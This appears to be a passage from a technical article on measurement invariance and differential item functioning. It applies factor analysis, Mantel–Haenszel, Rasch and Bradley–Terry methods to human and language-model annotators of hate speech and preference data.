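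The rule is a convention, and others have proposed different cut-offs. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated non-invariant data and found that a cut-off of 0.002 generally worked well. Researchers who compare dozens of countries sometimes use a looser cut-off and allow a fall of 0.02 for loadings. A finding of "metric invariance" can therefore depend on which cut-off the researcher uses.

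The equation also treats ratings as continuous, although a five-point scale allows only five values. Luong (2024), in *Measurement Invariance Testing Using Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Alignment Optimization*, observes that psychologists commonly ignore this problem. The alternative is to assume that the equation describes an annotator's continuous impression, which a set of thresholds divides into categories. For instance, an impression between the third and fourth thresholds becomes a 4. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts.

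Thresholds suit annotation well because annotators differ so much in how often they use the ends of a scale. A group that avoids 1 and 5 has outer thresholds further out than another group's, while the inner ones may be the same, and a single intercept can't describe that pattern. But an impression has no natural unit, so the software has to fix either its error variance or its total variance. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that questions can be invariant under one of these choices and not under the other.

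### Partial invariance and alignment

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. When it fails, the researcher can let the unequal intercepts differ across groups and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance. In the invented example, freeing group B's offensiveness intercept leaves danger and irresponsibility as anchors, and the estimated difference in harm correctly becomes zero. Researchers usually require at least two fully equal questions per construct. A few studies found this insufficient, but Leitgöb and colleagues cite a detailed 2019 simulation in which partial invariance worked under a range of conditions.

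The result depends on having the right anchors. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tests whether questions about child-rearing measure authoritarianism comparably across racial groups. It selects anchors using both theory and data, and takes them from other topics where no clearly neutral question is available. Taking anchors from other topics is a sensible precaution against a bias shared by the whole set of questions.

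Choosing anchors by hand becomes impractical with many groups. Muthén and Asparouhov point out that 50 countries make 1,225 pairs to compare on every question. Their solution, called alignment, begins with the configural model, where every group has its own intercepts ν₀ and loadings λ₀ and every construct has mean 0 and variance 1. Giving a group any other mean α and variance ψ leaves the fit exactly as it was, provided its parameters change to

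λ = λ₀ / √ψ and ν = ν₀ − α λ₀ / √ψ

Alignment chooses each group's α and ψ to make the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible between groups. It penalizes each difference by roughly its square root, which favors a few large differences over many medium ones. In the invented example with the higher intercept, the true version has intercept differences of 0, 0 and 12, for a penalty of 3.5. Assuming that group B sees 4 points more harm changes the differences to −4, −4 and 8 and raises the penalty to 6.8, so alignment picks the true version. Like the rule of picking the smallest total DIF, alignment fails when most questions share a bias.

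Muthén and Asparouhov suggest trusting the result when no more than about a quarter of the parameters differ between groups. In the civics test, which combined the 1999 data with a 2009 survey of the same countries, 22% of the parameters differed.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed a 2025 study of trust in scientists that had asked 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. The configural model had a CFI of 0.956. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.006, which they accepted, though it would have failed the 0.002 rule. Also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by a further 0.029, which they did not accept. The partial-invariance model did not converge on a solution.

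The configural model fit well overall but fit some countries poorly. When Yang and Ma fitted the model to each country separately, using the survey's weights, 31 of the 68 countries missed the more lenient of two fit standards, and Albania's CFI was 0.591. Without weights, only 12 countries missed that standard, and Albania's CFI was 0.898. Scalar invariance still failed when they kept only the 24 best-fitting countries.

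They then aligned each of the four constructs. In their main analysis, only benevolence and openness met their criteria. Integrity failed in all six versions of the analysis, while competence failed only in the main one. Ranking the countries by the aligned scores for benevolence and openness changed the positions of 62 of the 68, with a median move of three places.

Most of this movement comes from dropping two of the four constructs, rather than from correcting for non-invariance. Unaligned averages of the benevolence and openness questions also moved 62 countries, again by a median of three places. Alignment then moved 36 countries, by a median of one place. Dropping the two constructs also mostly explains why the original study's negative association between trust and populist attitudes to science disappeared in the reanalysis. The association differed significantly between the original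 scores and both kinds of two-construct score, but not between aligned and unaligned scores.

Even the small effect of alignment is hard to interpret. Yang and Ma penalized the square of each difference because that suits the statistic they used to judge success, though they say it isn't always the better choice. Squaring favors many medium differences over one large one. In the invented example, the penalty is 144 for the true version and 96 for the false one, so alignment would choose the false one. The result would be that group B sees 4 points more harm, the same as with plain averages. That probably helps explain why the aligned and unaligned rankings correlated at 0.995.

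### When many annotators judge many responses

In a survey, each row of data comes from a different person. In annotation, each rating belongs both to an annotator, who may be severe or lenient, and to a response, which may be more or less harmful. *Different kinds of interchangeable methods in multitrait-multimethod analysis* gives the basic way to separate them:

rating = response effect + annotator effect + residual

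Both effects can be large. In *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, people from many countries rated faces on 13 traits. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance on average, differences between faces for 10.0%, and particular raters' reactions to particular faces for 15.6%. Countries accounted for 1.4%. Harm ratings of chatbot answers probably depend more on what is being rated than impressions of faces do, but a researcher can't assume that individual differences between annotators are small.

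An ordinary factor analysis does not separate differences in how harmful the responses are from differences in how severely annotators rate them. Suppose two groups rate the same responses, but annotators in group B vary more in severity, meaning how readily they give high harm ratings. Severe annotators give higher ratings for danger, irresponsibility and offensiveness alike, so the covariances between these ratings are higher in group B, and the estimated variance of harm is larger there. If severity varies enough, unrelated questions can look like measures of one construct.

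Treating ratings as coming from separate people also overstates the evidence. Suppose 50 annotators in each group rate the same 150 responses, and annotators' personal averages have a standard deviation of 15 points. The gap between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of about 3 points, and adding responses barely reduces it. If all ratings together have a standard deviation of 30, an analysis that treats each group's 7,500 ratings as independent would put the standard error at about 0.5. A 2-point gap would then appear statistically significant, even though chance could easily produce it. When both groups rate the same responses, the analysis also has to account for the relation between their ratings of each response, because the standard multi-group method assumes separate samples.

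Better models exist for such data, though few people have applied them to preference data. The model in *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* lets each question's loading and thresholds vary by rater. The loadings vary around an average, and if a question's loading is the same for every rater, the question is equally closely tied to the construct for all of them. A researcher could extend the model to test whether an annotator's age or country predicts the loadings and thresholds. *Decomposing the True Score Variance in Rated Responses to Divergent Thinking-Tasks*, a 2024 study of creativity ratings, also separates raters from the things rated, but leaves a version for ordered categories to future work.

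All of these approaches to comparing constructs need several questions about each response, and few preference datasets have them.

### An early test on hate speech annotators

Sang and Stanton collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers, and had ten experts help write and vet 39 questions, such as whether a post encourages violence. Their 170 annotators answered these questions about one hateful post and one neutral one. Sang and Stanton then removed questions until a model with five constructs, including violence, fear and groundless accusation, fitted the answers to the remaining 13 well, with a CFI of 0.991. That figure overstates the fit, since they chose the questions using the same 170 people.

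They went on to compare annotators aged 18 to 33 with older ones:

| Restriction added | Rise in chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | p-value | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (configural) | – | – | – | 6294.8 |
| Equal loadings (metric) | 8.8 | 8 | 0.36 | 6262.5 |
| Equal intercepts (scalar) | 4.4 | 8 | 0.82 | 6225.9 |
| Equal error variances (strict) | 44.0 | 13 | 0.00003 | 6203.1 |

Follow-up tests showed that the questions on violence and groundless accusation caused the failure at the strict level. Sang and Stanton conclude that older people "express different beliefs" about such content.

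Their results don't support that. If the questions meant different things to older and younger people, the loadings or intercepts should differ, and neither differed detectably. If one group saw more violence in a post than the other, the constructs' averages would differ. Scalar invariance would have allowed Sang and Stanton to compare those averages, but they don't report that comparison. The groups differed instead in how widely their ratings scatter around the level that the construct predicts. One group might have answered less carefully or contained a wider mix of people, or some annotators may not have followed the slang.

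The older group had only 27 people, and the configural model has 49 parameters per group, so even the passes at the metric and scalar levels are weak evidence of invariance. On a single question, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for an ordinary test to detect it, so the analysis could easily have missed moderate differences in intercepts.

The rejection of the strict model is also doubtful. Tests of equal variances reject too often when ratings cluster at one end of the scale, as they probably do when people rate whether a neutral post threatens violence. BIC, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, is lowest (best) for the strict model. By this measure, letting the error variances differ between groups doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

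Two posts are also too few to estimate how responses vary in general. Sang and Stanton acknowledge this and recommend testing the questions on more posts, with several evaluations of each, to separate differences between annotators from other sources of variation.

One of their personality results bears more directly on meaning. They split annotators at the median on Conscientiousness, a trait that covers self-control and planning, and compared the halves on three questions about violence. Equal loadings held (p = 0.69), but equal intercepts narrowly failed (p = 0.047). If the difference in intercepts is real, more and less conscientious annotators who see the same degree of violence in a post give different average answers to at least one question.

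The evidence is thin, however. BIC still favors equal intercepts, while AIC, a similar index with a lighter penalty, favors letting them differ. Sang and Stanton examined five personality traits and five constructs, which allows up to 25 such tests. About one in 20 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. They also don't say which question differed or which half rated it higher, so readers can't tell what the two halves might have understood differently.

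## How is a single question or a single annotator tested?

Factor analysis compares a whole set of questions at once, while a test for differential item functioning (DIF) examines one question by comparing the answers of groups matched on the construct. A similar test works for annotators, because a strict annotator lowers ratings much as a demanding question does.

### Matching the groups

Suppose annotators answer several questions about each response, and a researcher suspects that one of them, "does this response encourage violence?", works differently for groups A and B. The researcher adds up each annotator's answers to the other questions about the response and uses the totals to sort the judgments into a mild and a severe stratum. Each stratum has 100 judgments from group A and 100 from group B, all from different annotators. The table shows how many of these judgments flag the response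 as encouraging violence.

| Stratum | Group A: flag | Group A: no flag | Group B: flag | Group B: no flag | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 2.67 |
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 2.67 |

In the mild stratum, the odds of a flag are 40 to 60 in group A and 20 to 80 in group B, so group A's odds are 2.67 times as high. The ratio is the same in the severe stratum.

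Comparing overall rates could hide this difference. If group B had seen worse responses, 20 mild and 180 severe, it would have flagged 112 of the 200, or 56%. That is close to group A's 60%, although group B is much less likely to flag a response at either level. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe the purpose of matching as comparing the comparable.

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the strata into one odds ratio. In each stratum, the researcher multiplies group A's flags by group B's non-flags and divides by the number of judgments. The sum of these figures goes on top of the fraction. The bottom is the same sum for group A's non-flags and group B's flags:

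(40 × 80/200 + 80 × 40/200) / (60 × 20/200 + 20 × 60/200) = 32/12 = 2.67

Mantel and Haenszel published the method in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer applied it to test questions in 1988. Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the result to its own scale of question difficulty by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which gives −2.3 here. A negative value means the question is harder for group B, or in this case that group B is less likely to flag a response.

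ETS sorts questions into three categories, which Zieky (2003) describes in *A DIF Primer*. The odds ratios in the table below are converted from the ETS values.

| Category | Rule | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | Below 1.0 in size, or not significantly different from zero | Below 1.53 |
| B, small to moderate | Everything between A and C | 1.53 to 1.89 |
| C, large | At least 1.5 in size and significantly above 1.0 | Above 1.89 |

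The −2.3 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the question falls in category C. With 20 judgments in place of each 100, the same −2.3 would not be significantly different from zero, and the question would be in category A. In a small dataset, category A may mean only that there were too few annotators to detect DIF.

An odds ratio of 2.67 is hard to picture, so ETS also describes DIF as the difference between the groups' rates, averaged over the strata, which is 20 percentage points in this example. Ratings on a five-point scale need other statistics. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997) compared several in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, including one that compares the matched groups' average ratings.

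### When the gap depends on the level of the construct

A single odds ratio can miss DIF that changes direction between strata. Suppose the two groups' figures in the severe stratum were swapped, so that group A flags 60 responses and group B flags 80. Group B would then flag half as many mild responses as group A but a third more severe ones. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio would be 22/22, or 1, which would suggest no DIF.

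Logistic regression can detect both patterns. The researcher fits

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where S is the matching score (here 0 for mild and 1 for severe) and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. In the original table, β₂ is −0.98 and β₃ is 0. The groups differ by the same amount at every level, which is called uniform DIF. With the severe figures reversed, β₂ is still −0.98 but β₃ is 1.96, so the gap depends on the level. This is non-uniform DIF. Uniform DIF corresponds roughly to an unequal intercept in factor analysis, and non-uniform DIF to an unequal loading.

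Both methods match on an observed score, which contains error. If group B's responses really are more harmful on average, a group B judgment with a given score will tend to come from a slightly more harmful response than a group A judgment with the same score. The question may then appear to have DIF when it has none. Adding questions makes the score more reliable, which reduces the problem.

Item-response tests model the construct as a latent variable. The researcher estimates the question's difficulty in each group, puts the estimates on a common scale and divides the difference by its standard error. A large result is evidence of differential item functioning (DIF). The simplest item-response model is the Rasch model, which assumes that every question is equally closely tied to the construct. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning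 Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) cites a proof by Holland and Thayer that the item-response and Mantel–Haenszel approaches agree under this model. If a question has no DIF in the Rasch sense, the true Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 1, given a suitable matching score.

### Choosing and purifying the anchors

All of these tests are somewhat circular, because the researcher looks for biased questions by matching people on their answers to other questions that may also be biased. ETS deals with this through a procedure called purification. It runs a preliminary analysis, removes any question with elevated DIF from the matching score, then matches people on the remaining questions and tests again. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) challenges the common assumption that purification always makes the results more accurate.

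In item-response tests, the anchors play the role of the matching score. Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis*, compare ways to choose them when nobody knows in advance which questions are sound:

| Method | Which questions serve as anchors | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All-other | Every question except the one under test | False alarms when DIF mostly favors one group |
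| Iterative backward | All others at first, minus those that show DIF | Can fail when many questions have DIF |
| Constant | A fixed number, often four, from the top of a ranking | A short anchor detects less DIF |
| Iterative forward | One question at first, then more in order of rank | Needs a large sample |

Suppose three of ten questions have DIF of −0.9 in log-odds and the other seven have none. When a researcher tests one of the seven unbiased questions against the other nine, those nine have an average DIF of −0.3, so the unbiased question appears to have DIF of +0.3. A biased question tested the same way appears to have DIF of −0.7. With enough annotators, all ten results are statistically significant, and the seven for the unbiased questions are false alarms.

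Effect sizes help here. An effect of 0.3 converts to about 0.7 on the ETS scale, which is category A whether or not it is significant, while an effect of 0.7 converts to about 1.6, which is large enough for category C. If the researcher removes the three category C questions from the anchor and repeats the test, the estimates become the true values, 0 and −0.9.

The constant and forward methods require a ranking of the questions from most to least likely to be sound. A researcher can produce one by testing each question against every other and counting the significant differences. In the example, a sound question differs from three others and a biased one from seven, so the sound questions come first. But if six of the ten questions shared the same bias, a sound question would differ from six others and a biased one from only four, so the biased questions would come first and become the anchors.

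Kopf and colleagues found in simulations that their new ranking methods reliably located suitable anchors when samples were large enough. They left out methods in which experts pick the anchors, because earlier studies had found experts' judgments unreliable. Other researchers skip the ranking and penalize DIF, which is similar to the rule of picking the smallest total. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that this approach also depends on many questions being free of DIF.

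None of this works if a dataset has only one question. The researcher could remove the circularity by matching on the response itself, comparing the two groups' answers about the same text. But if group B flags fewer responses, the reason could be this particular question or a reluctance to flag anything, and the dataset has no other answers to distinguish the two.

### What a flagged question means

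A question can show DIF without being flawed. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. The total score matches people mainly on algebra, so the geometry questions may show DIF because the groups differ in how much geometry they know. Similarly, if nine questions ask about danger and one asks about rudeness, the rudeness question may show DIF because the groups saw responses that were equally dangerous but not equally rude.

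In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. They treated the models as test takers and grouped them by developer, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 requests on which one developer's models did better than expected. The requests were of three kinds: direct, embedded in a longer text, and for copyrighted material. When the researchers matched the models separately on each kind, only one request was still flagged.

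This suggests that most of the 13 flags appeared because the overall score mixed several abilities. But Stewart and colleagues warn that the narrower scores come from the same requests they were testing, so those scores may have absorbed real differences between the developers. With so few models, the test could also easily have missed real differences.

Even when a question is correctly flagged, someone must still judge whether the difference between groups is unfair. In another of Zieky's examples, women find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but may be unfair on a test of general knowledge. ETS allows a category C question into a test only if the test needs it and a reviewer agrees that the difference isn't unfair. In annotation, suppose one group flags more responses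 because it recognises a coded insult that the other group misses. A developer who wants to detect insults should probably keep that question, and perhaps explain the insult to the other group.

### Adding annotators to the model

Annotators can differ from one another just as questions do. The many-facet Rasch model puts responses, questions and annotators on one scale:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

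The left-hand side is the log-odds that an annotator gives a rating of k rather than the one just below it. θ is the response's score, δ the question's difficulty, α the annotator's severity, and τ_k the threshold for that step of the scale. As in Kennedy and colleagues' work, a severe annotator is less likely to give high hate ratings.

Suppose a comment scores 1.5, the question's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree" is 0.3. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 1, so they are 2.72 times as likely to choose "agree" as "neither". For an annotator with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the two answers are equally likely. The log-odds for these two annotators would also differ by 1 on any other comment or question, because the other terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A similar cancellation links the Rasch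 model to the Bradley–Terry model.

The equation has no loadings, so it assumes that every annotator's ratings follow the construct equally closely. It also assumes that there is only one construct. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) relaxed both assumptions in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*. Ten people with similar backgrounds each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. The analysis treated the comments as test takers and the annotators as questions, and sorted the annotators into groups without using any information about them.

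The model split the ten annotators into groups of six and four. The two groups' racism scores for the same comments correlated at only 0.60, and the groups disagreed most about political comments. Annotator severity doesn't explain the split, since both groups contained strict and lenient annotators. The model estimates that the strictest annotator would call a comment of average severity racist about 2% of the time, and the most lenient about 55% of the time. Ten annotators are too few to show how common either way of judging is, but the result suggests that people with similar demographics can differ in more than severity. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) similarly estimates the groups along with the DIF, so researchers don't have to define them by age, race or country.

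### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest published test of this kind uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy and colleagues collected in 2019 from American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Annotators first picked out the groups that a comment was about. They then answered ten questions, which covered:

- the comment's sentiment
- whether it was respectful, insulting or humiliating
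- whether it presented the group as inferior or superior
- whether it dehumanised the group
- whether it called for violence or for killing large numbers of people
- whether it attacked or defended the group
- whether it was hate speech

The last question allowed yes, no or unclear, and the others had five possible answers. People did not use all five consistently, so researchers later merged some of them. For example, they reduced the questions on violence and genocide to two answers each.

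The model can distinguish a severe annotator from one who happened to see mild comments only if annotators have comments in common. Each annotator rated 20 ordinary comments, each of which went to four annotators, and 6 comments from a small reference set that many more people rated. Kennedy and colleagues also gave every annotator comments from across the full range of hatefulness. They report a reliability of 94% for the estimates of annotators' general severity, but this figure does not cover how an annotator treats particular kinds of comment.

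The latter kind of difference is called differential rater functioning (DRF). Sachdeva and colleagues used three methods to look for it in annotators' ratings of comments about their own racial group.

They fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, with the same question difficulties in both fits. This gave each annotator two severities. They subtracted the severity for Black-targeting comments from the severity for white-targeting ones and called the result the annotator's lean. A positive lean means that the annotator rates Black-targeting comments as more hateful than white-targeting comments with the same score.

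Among the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. When the target changes from white to Black, a typical Black annotator's odds of giving the next higher rating are multiplied by 1.42, and a typical white annotator's by 0.97. Both groups are therefore more sensitive to comments about their own group, as the paper concludes, although one sentence in it mistakenly describes them as more lenient.

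They fitted the model to all these comments together and added an interaction term for each combination of annotator and target. More Black annotators than white annotators were especially sensitive to Black-targeting comments, and the reverse was true of white-targeting comments. For most annotators, the term did not differ significantly from zero. A developer can use this method to find individual annotators whose ratings need review.

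**Group interactions.** They replaced the individual terms with 64 terms, one for each combination of the annotator's race and the target's race. In most racial groups, annotators gave higher hate ratings to comments about their own group. The effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latino annotators, although they had also rated many comments.

### How much the leans show

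The Black and white medians differ by 0.38, which converts to about 0.9 on the ETS scale. That is just below the cut-off of 1.0, so ETS would treat a gap of this size on a test question as negligible. The comparison is rough, because a median lean isn't a Mantel–Haenszel statistic, but it suggests the average effect is modest.

Individual leans are much less certain than the medians. The 4,276 annotators made 7,333 annotations of white-targeting comments, an average of fewer than two each. The spread of leans within each group, from about −4 to 4, is probably largely noise. The leans have a correlation of 0.77 with the annotator interactions, but both come from the same ratings, so the correlation doesn't independently confirm the leans.

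The zero point of the leans is also arbitrary. In either of the separate fits, a constant can be subtracted from every severity and added to every comment's score if the thresholds are adjusted to compensate, and this shifts everyone's lean by the same amount. Rasch software usually sets the average severity to zero in each fit. Most of the annotators were white, so the white annotators' median lean would be close to zero under that convention even if they were biased. The data support a gap of 0.38 between the groups, but they can't show which group treats the two kinds of comment evenly.

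This affects what a developer should do about the gap. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend training the majority group to be as sensitive as the minority group, because the majority lacks the minority's experience of hate speech. Their argument is reasonable, but it is based on a view about whose judgment to trust, not on the estimates.

The leans also don't show that Black and white annotators understand the questions differently. None of the three methods lets a question's difficulty depend on the annotator's race, so none of them tests for DIF. More than 50 people rated one comment, an insult aimed at a Black woman. Black annotators found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, but the two groups gave similar ratings for violence. This could be a sign of DIF, or the groups may have agreed about violence because the comment wasn't violent. Testing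 all ten questions for DIF would only require adding a term for each combination of question and annotator group, and the corpus is large enough to try it.

### Language models as annotators

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol gave the ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. When they built a hatefulness scale from the models' answers alone, its ranking of 5,990 comments correlated at 0.916 with the ranking from human answers.

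That is close agreement, but the comments ranged from supportive to genocidal, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Preference data often asks annotators to choose between two acceptable responses, where small differences matter more.

Sachdeva and Boudol next fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they gave high hate ratings more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with a human annotator with a severity of zero, GPT-5.4's odds of giving the next rating up are about 1.2 times as high, and Llama's about 3.6 times. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe and so closer to the median human.

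A constant difference in severity is easy to correct, but differences that depend on the question are a bigger problem. These were significant in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The paper's figure marks results with p-values below 0.1, and if the count uses the same cut-off, about nine would be significant by chance. All nine models were more likely to call comments hate speech than their overall severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

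Two comments illustrate this. In one, the writer swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. Although 65% of people said it was dehumanising, only two of the nine models did. The other described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also said that it called for genocide, and only one model did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally. The genocide question asks about the deliberate killing of a large group, so the models' answers may well fit its wording better. But their answers are not interchangeable with people's, and this is better evidence of a difference in meaning than anything in the earlier study of human annotators.

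Agreement among the models would not have revealed the problem. On the hate speech question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people, but the models may agree more only because they interpret the question the same way.

The models' ratings also depended on the target of the comment. This effect was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. Every model gave higher hate ratings to comments about Muslims than the human scores predicted, and most gave lower ones to comments about gay people. The less capable models rated comments about Black people higher than predicted, while the more capable ones generally rated them lower.

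The human scores served as the anchor, so these results don't prove that the models are biased. If the human annotators were too tolerant of anti-Muslim comments, an even-handed model would appear too strict about those comments. Most of these annotators were probably white, and the earlier study suggests they may have leanings of their own.

Some of the models were also sensitive to the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of giving the next rating up fell by nearly half. The four affected models were the least capable by the index the researchers used, so newer models may be less affected. The study covers one topic, mostly in English, with one answer per model for each comment.

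When a developer replaces human annotators with language models, the effect depends on how the labels are used. Sorting comments roughly from supportive to hateful should work well, given the correlation of 0.916. Deciding which comments to remove is riskier, because a model that labels comments as hate speech more readily will remove more of them. Subtracting the model's average severity would correct part of this, but not the part specific to the hate speech question. It would also leave the model stricter about comments on Muslims than about comments on gay people, relative to human annotators. Switching to pairwise choices wouldn't remove that difference, since it affects which comment the model picks as worse when the two target different groups.

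A developer can measure these differences only if people and models rate some of the same responses on several questions. In this study, 70 reference comments were enough to estimate each model's severity and to find differences between questions. Those comments covered too few of the target groups, so comparing targets required the larger set of 5,990. A developer could use the same design for safety ratings of chatbot conversations, such as those in the DICES dataset, but would first have to write questions that cover the range of harm and check that people understand them the same way.

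## How can the test be run on pairwise choices?

Most preference data records which of two responses an annotator preferred, so a researcher has no ratings to factor-analyse and no total score for matching annotators. The researcher can instead fit the Bradley–Terry model to each group's choices and compare the scores it gives the responses. The main difficulty is that these scores will differ between two groups with the same opinion of every response if one group chooses less consistently.

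### How the Rasch and Bradley–Terry models are related

The Rasch and Bradley–Terry models share a formula. *An Unconditional Likelihood Ratio for Testing Item Homogeneity in the Rasch Model* gives the chance that a person answers a test question correctly as θε/(1 + θε), where θ is the person's ability and ε is the question's easiness. Dividing the top and bottom by ε gives θ/(θ + 1/ε), which is the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a person of strength θ beats a question of strength 1/ε. In annotation, the contest is between a response and an annotator's threshold, and the annotator flags the response if it wins.

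A pairwise choice removes the effect of an annotator's severity, which is their threshold for flagging a comment. Suppose two annotators separately judge comments with hatefulness scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The annotator with a severity of 0 flags only the first comment 30.9% of the time and only the second 11.4% of the time. For the annotator with a severity of 1, these figures are 38.7% and 14.3%. Both are 2.72 times as likely to flag only the first comment as only the second, so when they flag exactly one, it is the first 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same 73% for a choice between responses whose scores differ by 1.

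Severity therefore has no effect on pairwise choices, but groups can still differ in their scores and in how consistently they choose.

### What a group's choices determine

With a term for choice consistency, the model for group g is

log-odds of choosing i over j = λ_g (s_gi − s_gj)

where s_gi is the group's score for response i and λ_g is its consistency. Doubling λ_g and halving all the group's scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the choices determine only the product of the two. Software usually sets λ to 1. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is just another way of saying that only the product is estimated.

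Suppose three groups compare responses X, Y and Z to the same prompt, and a researcher fits the model to each group's choices with λ set to 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of X, Y, Z | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Choose Y over X | 73% | 62% | 88% |
| Choose Z over Y | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| Choose Z over X | 88% | 73% | 73% |

Groups A and B rank the responses in the same order, with Y halfway between the others. Their results match what we would see if both groups had scores of 0, 1 and 2 but B was half as consistent as A. Group C judges the responses differently and prefers Y to Z.

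Comparing raw scores would be misleading here. Z has a score of 2 in group A and 1 in both B and C, so B seems to agree with C about Z. If each group made 100 choices on each pair in exactly the proportions shown, a test of equal raw scores would also separate A from B, with a chi-squared statistic of 12.8 on 2 degrees of freedom against a 5% critical value of 5.99. The researcher should instead compare ratios of gaps between scores, because consistency cancels out of them. Y's lead over X is half of Z's lead over X in groups A and B, and twice Z's lead in group C.

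Group B's low consistency might mean that its members often change their minds, or that they are individually firm but disagree with one another. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator's choice is fixed but that annotators have different biases. They note that the same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the choice itself. Asking the same people twice would help to distinguish these cases.

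### The proportionality test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard solution in 1993, in a marketing journal. Their test lets consistency differ between groups, then checks whether the scores are proportional. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, used it to compare ways of presenting travel options to people in Beijing. For two groups of annotators, the steps are:

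1. Fit the model to each group separately and add the two log-likelihoods to get L₁.
2. Fit one set of scores to both groups, but multiply the scores by a ratio λ for one of them. Find the λ that gives the highest log-likelihood, L₂.
3. Compare 2(L₁ − L₂) with the chi-squared distribution. A large value means that the scores are not proportional.
4. If the scores pass, set λ to 1, refit the model to get L₃, and compare 2(L₂ − L₃) with chi-squared on 1 degree of freedom. A large value means that the groups differ in consistency.

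If the scores aren't proportional, the researcher should stop at step 3, because no single ratio then describes how the groups' consistency differs.

The degrees of freedom at step 3 are the number of parameters in the separate models minus the number in the joint one. With K responses and G groups, each separate model has K − 1 free scores, since one response serves as the zero point. The joint model has K − 1 free scores and G − 1 ratios. The difference is (G − 1)(K − 2).

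For the invented groups, this gives 1 degree of freedom per comparison, so the 5% cut-off is 3.84. A and B have a statistic of 0 at step 3 and 12.8 at step 4, so the researcher correctly concludes that they share scores but differ in consistency. A and C have a statistic of about 59 at step 3, far above the cut-off. The best joint model for A and C gives Y and Z the same score, a view that neither group holds.

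If the groups share only two responses, the test has no degrees of freedom, because one group's gap between them can always be rescaled to match another's. If they share P prompts with two responses each, the test has (G − 1)(P − 1) degrees of freedom and checks whether the ratio of the groups' log-odds is the same for every pair. This assumes that the groups' relative consistency doesn't depend on the prompt. A group that knows little about programming may choose more randomly on programming prompts alone, and it would then fail the test even if it had the same idea of helpfulness as the other groups.

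Consistency can also change during a session. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) had 1,799 people each make 15 choices between descriptions of health and lifespan. They compared the first, middle and last five choices to look for learning and fatigue. Their model had 21 coefficients instead of response scores, so the test had (3 − 1)(21 − 1) = 40 degrees of freedom. Annotation teams could run the same check, because if one group works longer sessions than another, fatigue could look like a difference in consistency between the groups.

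### Passing without agreement

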